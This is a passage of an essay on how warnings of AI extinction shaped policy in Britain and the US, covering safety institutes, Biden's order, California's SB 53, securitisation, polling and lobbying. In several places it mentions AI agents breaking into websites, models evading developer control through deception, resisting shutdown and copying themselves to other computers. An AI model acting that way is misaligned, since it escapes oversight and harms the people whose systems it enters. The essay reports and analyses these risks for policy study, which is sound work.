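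The institute's budget also grew after its name changed, while ministers were saying less about extinction and delaying the AI bill they had promised. The 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million.

By then the institute had allies outside government. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for the extra money, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts it as a win. techUK values the institute's expertise and the influence it gives Britain abroad. Patashnik thinks this kind of support protects a reform. But companies that like a testing institute might well oppose giving it the power to block their products.

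The institute's legal position is weaker than its finances. It is a directorate of the technology department, and no Act of Parliament established it, so a minister could merge or close it without a vote. The US Congress once had its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but Republicans defunded it after winning control of Congress in 1994, according to Patashnik's essay *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (Washington Monthly, 2020).

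When Andy Burnham warned MPs about AI in November 2026, he read from the institute's letter. Sunak's alarm had helped create the institute, which could supply evidence to a prime minister from another party three years later.

### Biden's order and the American testing body

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety tests to the government. Its description of dangerous models included ones that could evade human control through deception. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so without Congress, which he would have needed to repeal a law.

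The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in the weeks after the order, survived the revocation. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems. It could still test American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In Peters and Hogwood's terms this is close to succession, because an administration that rejected the order still wanted somebody in government to test AI. But the American body's budget, which Mint puts at $10 million a year, is much smaller than its British counterpart's.

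Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations also outlived his order. It appears in California's law on advanced AI, in Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill and in the FRONTIER Act. Policymakers who need a number tend to copy an existing one, so even a cancelled policy can shape later ones.

### State laws

State legislators turned the warnings into legal duties while Congress was still debating them. Moving an argument to a friendlier institution is an old tactic, which political scientists call venue shopping. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger.

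Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who warn about such risks, but developers do not need permission to release a model.

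SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user. An incident could meet this definition and still be millions of times smaller than extinction. Legislators turned a claim about the fate of humanity into a specific risk for companies to assess and report.

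Patashnik's essay helps explain why the second bill, SB 53, succeeded. He advises reformers to divide their opponents, for example with methane limits that some oil companies could meet more easily than their competitors. Several AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 required little new work from them, and Anthropic endorsed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it.

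The table shows what became of the main measures from this period.

| Measure | Legal basis | After a change of government | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Ministers' decision | Labour kept it, then renamed it | Larger budget, no statute |
| Biden's executive order | President's signature | Trump revoked it | No longer in force |
| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department's decision | Trump's administration renamed it | Small budget, no statute |
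| California's SB 53 | State law | Not yet tested | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law | Not yet tested | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The two state laws look the most secure, but neither has yet faced a hostile government in its own state. In the research in Patashnik's essay, which covers 111 notable federal repeals between 1877 and 2012, the chance of repeal rises for about ten years after a significant law passes and then drops sharply. SB 53 has been law for only 14 months. Congress could also override both laws, and that threat has already led to several fights over preemption.

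California's 2026 law on independent auditors may help protect other AI laws. If auditing AI becomes profitable, auditors will have a reason to defend the rules that create demand for their work, whether or not they think AI could kill anyone.

### Whether only an extreme warning opens the window

Researchers had campaigned against biased algorithms for years, but no prime minister had held a world summit on the subject. Rival governments could also discuss extinction together, because no country would gain from it. The events of 2023 are therefore good evidence that an extreme warning can attract leaders whom narrower concerns do not. The evidence is not conclusive, because the warnings followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had astonished many politicians on their own.

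Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that social media discussion of AI influenced what members of Congress paid attention to when it concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics. Perhaps legislators responded to the concerns they already shared. A warning about human extinction could also fail to get their attention, unless somebody connects it to national security or jobs.

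The measures that lasted all connected existential risk to more familiar concerns. Britain's AI Security Institute works on criminal misuse and weapons as well as loss of control, its American counterpart serves national security, and California's law defines the harm it covers in terms of deaths and financial damage. Extreme warnings appear to be better at getting AI onto the agenda than at passing a bill, since a bill needs votes from legislators who doubt those warnings.

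### Incidents and warnings

Ministers gave other reasons for the money they announced in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) mentions cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats", and argues that managing them would make investors more confident and encourage businesses to adopt AI. techUK puts the AI security part of the package at more than £415 million.

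Recent incidents are a likelier cause of this spending than speeches about extinction. AFP reported that governments and companies had shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. It also reported that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The Treasury announced its plans on 24 October, and officials could hardly have designed the whole package in two days in response to the PHP flaws. But the attack on Hugging Face in July could have influenced it.

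The warnings may still have affected how officials understood the incidents. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents". A government that had never heard of loss of control might have treated an AI agent's break-in to a website as ordinary hacking and left it to the existing cyber agency. Because people had spent three years describing systems that act against their makers' wishes, officials already had a category for such incidents. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland that supports this interpretation. Birkland found that whether a dramatic event opens a policy window depends partly on how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it.

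Comparing 2023 with 2026 gives a rough idea of the separate effects of warnings, new models and incidents. In 2023 there were warnings and impressive new models but no comparable incident, and governments produced a summit, two institutes and an executive order. In 2026 there were all three, and Britain added money and a new unit. Neither combination had led to a federal law on advanced AI by 4 December 2026. Warnings and new capabilities seem to have been enough for governments to create expert bodies, while incidents helped persuade a finance ministry to expand one.

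### What repeated alarms cost

Nobody would be left to confirm a warning of extinction that came true, but such warnings can look foolish if the danger passes or somebody prevents it. How much credibility a failed warning loses depends on how confidently it was stated.

A cautious warning can remain credible after many years without a disaster, provided the audience remembers that it was cautious. In an invented example, a senator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a researcher's estimate of the risk of disaster by 2030 is correct, and that otherwise there is no danger. If the researcher puts the risk at 10 per cent and 2030 passes safely, the senator should think there is a 47 per cent chance that the estimate was correct. If the researcher had put the risk at 90 per cent, that chance would fall to 9 per cent. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone before the decade ends.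 If people remember this as a prediction that it would, and 2030 passes safely, the researchers who agreed with Coxon will lose more credibility than they deserve to.

Existential warnings have not lost their effect through repetition so far. Congressional interest rose in 2023, dipped in 2024, and rose again in 2025 and 2026. This fits Downs's observation that problems that have gone through the issue-attention cycle get more attention on average than those that have not. But AI was also much more capable each time interest returned, so the record doesn't show how legislators would react to a fourth round of warnings if AI had stopped improving.

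### Tying the agenda to one party

The Conservative Environment Network, a group that encourages British Conservatives to support environmental policies, had more than 130 MPs at its peak. After the 2024 general election it had 49, which lgonza and a co-author cite as evidence that organising within a single party is fragile. (Their own table also gives a current figure of 80, which they do not explain.)

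The number fell mainly because the Conservatives went from 365 seats in 2019 to 121 in 2024. At its peak, the network included about 37 per cent of Conservative MPs, and the 49 who belonged after the 2024 election were about 40 per cent. Conservative MPs were therefore no less likely to belong to the network after the defeat.

Their share of the party did not give them control of its policy. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which Parliament had passed in 2008 with support from nearly all MPs. Seventeen years of broad support did not stop one party from turning against the Act, though it remains in force because the Conservatives are in opposition.

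A single election threatens AI safety less in Britain than in America, because ControlAI recruits from every British party. In America, the sponsors of the proposed ban on superintelligence are on the left, and Trump has called the threat a hoax. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. They could pass many more state laws like California's. But Patashnik describes research finding that, for the same total number of votes, a law is more likely to last if some members of both parties voted for it. The eight Republicans in the new AI caucus may therefore matter more to a law's survival than dozens of extra Democrats.

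### Whether durable law needs sincere supporters

Insincere support can be enough to make a policy last. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how Johnson invited leaders of the American Medical Association to the White House after Congress had passed Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The leaders thought the press conference was about Vietnam. When a reporter asked whether doctors would boycott Medicare, Johnson said that of course they would support the law of the land, and told the most senior of them to confirm it, which he did. The programme was running within a year and its beneficiaries became attached to it, so what the doctors had privately wanted hardly mattered.

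An AI law could work in the same way. A company has to file an incident report even if the legislators who voted for the requirement were only thinking of the next election. But sincere support does not protect a policy that depends on one person's signature. Biden's order ended on the day he left office, even though he may have meant every word of it.

Sincerity probably matters more when legislators write a law or have to repair it. Patashnik and Zelizer note that Congress often passes symbolic laws as a form of position-taking. A senator who wants only the credit has little reason to fight for a testing agency's budget or its power to see a company's models, or to return to the subject after media coverage ends.

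Even popular laws can need that second effort. The original Social Security Act of 1935 collected taxes from 1937 but would not have paid regular pensions until 1942, and its supporters began to worry that it would not survive. In 1939 Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and increased them. AI laws will need amending sooner, because developers may find ways to build dangerous systems with fewer than 10^26 operations. Somebody will have to notice and change the threshold, probably in a year when extinction is not in the news.

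## Whether existential warnings make the agenda more or less legitimate

A durable AI policy is not necessarily legitimate, because a law can last for decades even if its makers ignored the people it affects. Legitimacy matters especially here because some proposals are severe. The Sanders bill, for example, would halt the most advanced AI development and make violations punishable by prison in order to prevent a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

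### By, for and with the people

Governments depend on people obeying laws they dislike, even when they could easily get away with breaking them. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that people do so when they accept the government's right to decide. In modern democracies, Scharpf thinks, this acceptance comes from two sources. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from leaders responding to what citizens want, mainly because voters can remove them. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from policies that solve problems citizens can't solve on their own. Success in one cannot fully make up for failure in the other.

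*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a third test, throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between citizens' demands and the resulting policy. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) lists its five criteria as efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. A legislature that heard only from one industry would do badly on the last two, however popular its laws were. Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about the European Union, but their tests apply just as well to Congress or Parliament.

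Scharpf also argues that a policy needs a stronger justification the more it interferes with life, liberty or property. Britain's AI Security Institute spends taxpayers' money but cannot stop anyone from selling a product, so it needs a much weaker justification than a ban would.

Extinction risk makes the first two tests harder to apply. Only Americans elect Congress, but a disaster caused by an American company could kill people everywhere, and a ban could deprive people abroad of new medicines. Since Congress affects foreigners whether it acts or not, their lack of a vote is not a good argument for either course. Results are also hard to judge, because the absence of a disaster could mean that a ban worked or that there was never any danger. Citizens would have to judge the policy by smaller results, such as whether inspectors find serious faults in AI models and whether companies fix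 them.

### Threats to survival and exceptional measures

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, a speaker with enough authority to be heard declares that a nation, a way of life or humanity itself faces a threat to its survival, and asks for measures that the usual rules would not allow. This is only an attempt at securitisation until the audience accepts the argument, at least enough that leaders could justify such measures.

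Securitisation theory does not depend on whether the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally regard securitisation as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics, though they accept that it is sometimes necessary. Even justified fear can shorten debate, increase secrecy and make opponents look disloyal.

Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency, but his remedy was a bill, which Congress would have to pass. Alex Sobel likewise asked the Commons to vote. Both made drastic proposals through the normal procedure for making laws.

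Emergency shutdown powers fit the theory better because an official would use them without a new vote. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would decide what counts as imminent, perhaps on evidence that few other people could see.

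One good reason to let a single official order a shutdown is that an AI agent could keep copying itself to other computers before a committee could meet. As Scharpf describes, the more people who can block a government's abuse of power, the less able the government is to act. For shutdown orders, it is probably best to let the official act quickly and require a review soon afterwards. Sobel's amendment did this by giving Parliament and the High Court a role soon after any shutdown. A legislature could also make each order expire after a few weeks unless legislators voted to extend it.

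The Sanders bill's definition of superintelligence raises a similar difficulty. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the abilities to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one criterion were enough, regulators might be able to ban existing systems, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. People who support a ban on machines that could end humanity have not necessarily agreed to a ban on these systems.

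Critics of securitisation should also examine the race with China, which politicians use to justify exceptional measures. President Trump's order against state AI laws did not need a vote in Congress, so it was procedurally more exceptional than the proposed bans.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Many researchers who study discrimination, false information and other existing harms think talk of extinction takes attention away from those harms. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with the editorial and also mentions a Washington Post article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk".

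Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

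The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

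Participants in the experiments could rate every danger highly, but a committee with limited time has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the study does not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That is a fair reading of the evidence about the public, but it goes too far when applied to legislatures.

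The evidence about legislatures is mixed. In the Senate hearings of 2023, senators' questions about jobs and music often displaced warnings about extinction. In the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg collected, employment took up a growing share of talk about AI between 2023 and 2026, while warnings of extinction also spread. ChatGPT and its successors could have caused both trends. The plans for the new Congress that Crowell & Moring describe also cover much more than survival. Senator Mark Warner, for example, wants a fund for retraining workers, financed by revenue linked to AI data centres.

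Specialist bodies are a better example for the critics. Britain's AI Security Institute does not focus on bias. An institute that hires experts in biological weapons and loss of control has fewer posts for experts in discrimination, even if the public worries about both kinds of harm. A government can avoid this by funding separate work on discrimination, which would be a better remedy than asking people who fear extinction to stop warning about it.

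### Who pays and who gets a meeting

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, was paying for technology fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A fellow can advise a senator every day, though voters may never learn who pays them. ControlAI helped write British proposals. Critics say a small group of donors is buying influence that other citizens don't have.

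AI companies use the same methods. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congressional offices are short of money and technical knowledge, so they have good reason to accept experts from either source. They could reduce the harm by publishing who pays each fellow and keeping fellows away from bills that would directly benefit their funders.

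Companies also had far more meetings with British ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, about five a week. They found that industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined and ControlAI had none.

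The compilers' ties to ControlAI give them a reason to make its opponents look powerful. Their totals are also hard to reconcile with their ratio of 8.7 to one, since 28 non-industry meetings would imply about 244 with industry, leaving some 42 of the 314 unexplained. They may have counted participants instead of meetings to calculate the ratio. But they took the data from official disclosures, so other researchers can repeat the count. Even a much lower ratio would show that industry dominated the department's formal meetings on AI.

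The imbalance in these meetings weakens the complaint that campaigners who warn of extinction have captured AI policy, at least in Britain. Ministers do need to meet the companies they might regulate, and a meeting doesn't prove improper influence. The campaigners should still follow the same disclosure standards as the companies. Neither the companies nor ControlAI represents people who think AI is harming them now, such as workers managed by an algorithm, who may have no lobbyist.

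The same concern applies to closed meetings such as the Senate's Insight Forums. Schmidt's criteria of transparency and openness would favour publishing who attended and what they asked for, even if the discussion stayed private.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of large technology companies, complained in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (2023) that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation. She said it limited them, for example, to artificial general intelligence or to models above a certain threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Vox also reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules.

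Many Americans share this distrust. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78 per cent thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power. The voluntary accord that the heads of six companies signed with Trump in September must have added to that suspicion, because a company can sign it and still object to any binding law.

But scientists outside the companies give the same warning. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette" and says the companies themselves are telling governments that success might end human life. Russell is a university professor with no frontier model to advertise, and Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon gave up jobs at AI companies. They could all be wrong, but marketing is a poor explanation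 for their warnings.

The proposed laws are also less convenient for the companies than the warnings are. A ban on superintelligence would prevent OpenAI from building what it says it wants to build. The compulsory tests in Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would apply only to the largest developers, so safety costs would not keep small competitors out of the market. West's objection is still a good one against a law that regulates only future systems. Legislators can answer it by also regulating products already on sale, without having to decide whether the companies' fears are genuine.

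### What the public has asked for

The case for a democratic mandate starts with a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

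The first result at least partly reflects public concern that came well before that month's alarm and Congress's sudden interest. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a survey in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down, and about three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought it could eventually threaten humanity's existence. A think tank that favours caution commissioned the 2023 poll and may have chosen questions that suited it, but the later pollsters found similar levels of concern.

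Republicans may have become less worried over the summer. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 66 per cent of them thought AI was advancing too quickly, but in the AP-NORC poll only about half did. Between the two polls, Trump called the extinction threat a hoax, though the pollsters' different methods could also explain the gap. If opinion did shift, the president may have persuaded some of his supporters, or his opposition may have made the question a test of loyalty to him.

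Wanting slower AI development is also different from wanting a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others. But very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These answers are hard to combine into one policy. They fit well with compulsory testing, but not with the halt to all frontier development that the new advocacy group Irreplaceable wants, according to the Associated Press.

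Superintelligence is a narrower target than AI in general, so people could support a ban on it and still want better chatbots. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in a 2023 poll for the same think tank, 63 per cent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. That result supports the ban but not necessarily the Sanders bill's much broader pause, which would affect models that are far from superintelligent.

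#### Extinction or data centres

The midterm elections gave the Democrats a stronger claim to a mandate, but it is unclear what for. Crowell & Moring describe the subject of a question in the NBC exit poll as "AI and data centers", while *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, mentions only data centres. In the poll, 23 per cent of voters called that subject crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a major factor. If the question combined AI and data centres, a voter angry about an electricity bill and one afraid of extinction could have given the same answer.

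Voters were much clearer about data centres. In the same poll, 76 per cent would oppose a new one in their community. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures in ten states on restricting data centres. Voters went against the industry in all of them except one in Harwood, North Dakota. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) points out that data centres were not voters' top issue, and that most Republicans who opposed them still voted Republican.

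Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fears of losing their jobs and paying more for energy. He also mentioned corruption. Although he had good reason to mention fear of extinction too, he is not quoted as doing so.

A few winners did connect the issues. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, built his House campaign around opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Even in his district, the result doesn't show how many people voted for him because he supported a pause.

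Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, but that the form this will take is unclear. The polls show support for action to keep AI under human control, and the elections show support for restricting data centres. Neither shows that a majority voted for an international ban on superintelligence. Legislators can still propose one, because elections also give them authority to use their own judgement, but they should defend it on its merits and not claim that voters ordered it.

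The public may not trust politicians to handle AI. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue. Only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

### Whether insincerity does damage of its own

One view is that a legislator who warns of extinction without believing in it damages democracy, even if the resulting law is good, because citizens need to know politicians' true reasons to hold them to account. People who vote for a legislator because they think she fears superintelligence expect her to keep working on it when it is no longer popular. If she doesn't fear it, they have misjudged what she is likely to do. Her opponents are also worse off, because they spend their time disproving an argument that never influenced her. If she really wants to punish technology companies, her opponents can't debate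 whether the companies deserve it.

Politicians who hide their alarm create the same difficulty. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The study tested messages on 1,063 people. A politician who fears extinction could follow this advice honestly by talking about job losses, if they also worry her. It would be dishonest to tell voters that a shutdown power was only for use against hackers if she meant it mainly for superintelligence, because voters might want different limits on a power meant for that purpose.

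The opposing view is that public reasons and results matter more than motives. David Runciman argues in *Political Hypocrisy* (2008) that democratic politicians cannot avoid some hypocrisy, and that demanding complete sincerity makes politics worse. He worries more about politicians who deceive others or themselves about this, for instance by claiming to be free of the hypocrisy they condemn in everyone else. Accusations of insincerity are common in the debate about AI. Trump calls the danger a hoax, while his opponents say the industry's allies care only about money. Either accusation could be true of some people, but voters could not learn from it how dangerous AI is.

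Elizabeth Markovits makes a related argument in *The Politics of Sincerity* (2008), which draws on Plato and the Athenian ideal of frank speech. She argues that people tired of political spin look for a plain speaker, which distracts them from whether the speaker's claims are true and what they mean ethically. Politicians can also perform plain speaking. One who says "I'm terrified" may move an audience more than one who reads out safety test results, although the results are more useful for deciding how to vote.

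Public debate can make insincere people behave better. A senator who wants to hurt a company that funded her opponent has to give reasons that other people can accept, and those reasons limit what she can ask for. The political theorist Jon Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. Scharpf questions how well it works in practice, because election campaigns are poorly suited to finding the truth and parties compete for office as well as for good policy.

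The Iraq war shows why sincerity is not enough to make a decision legitimate. Tony Blair defended the 2003 invasion partly by saying that he had done what he believed was right. In 2016, the official inquiry led by John Chilcot concluded that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with more certainty than the intelligence justified. Even if Blair believed what he said, Parliament approved the war on a misleading account of the evidence.

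Insincerity does the most damage when citizens have to rely on a politician's word. If a bill rests on published experiments, other scientists can check them, and it hardly matters whether its sponsor is frightened or ambitious. A minister who shuts down a company's systems on the basis of secret intelligence is asking for much more trust, so feigning alarm would be a serious abuse. A judge could examine the intelligence in private within days of the order, without having to find out what the minister felt.
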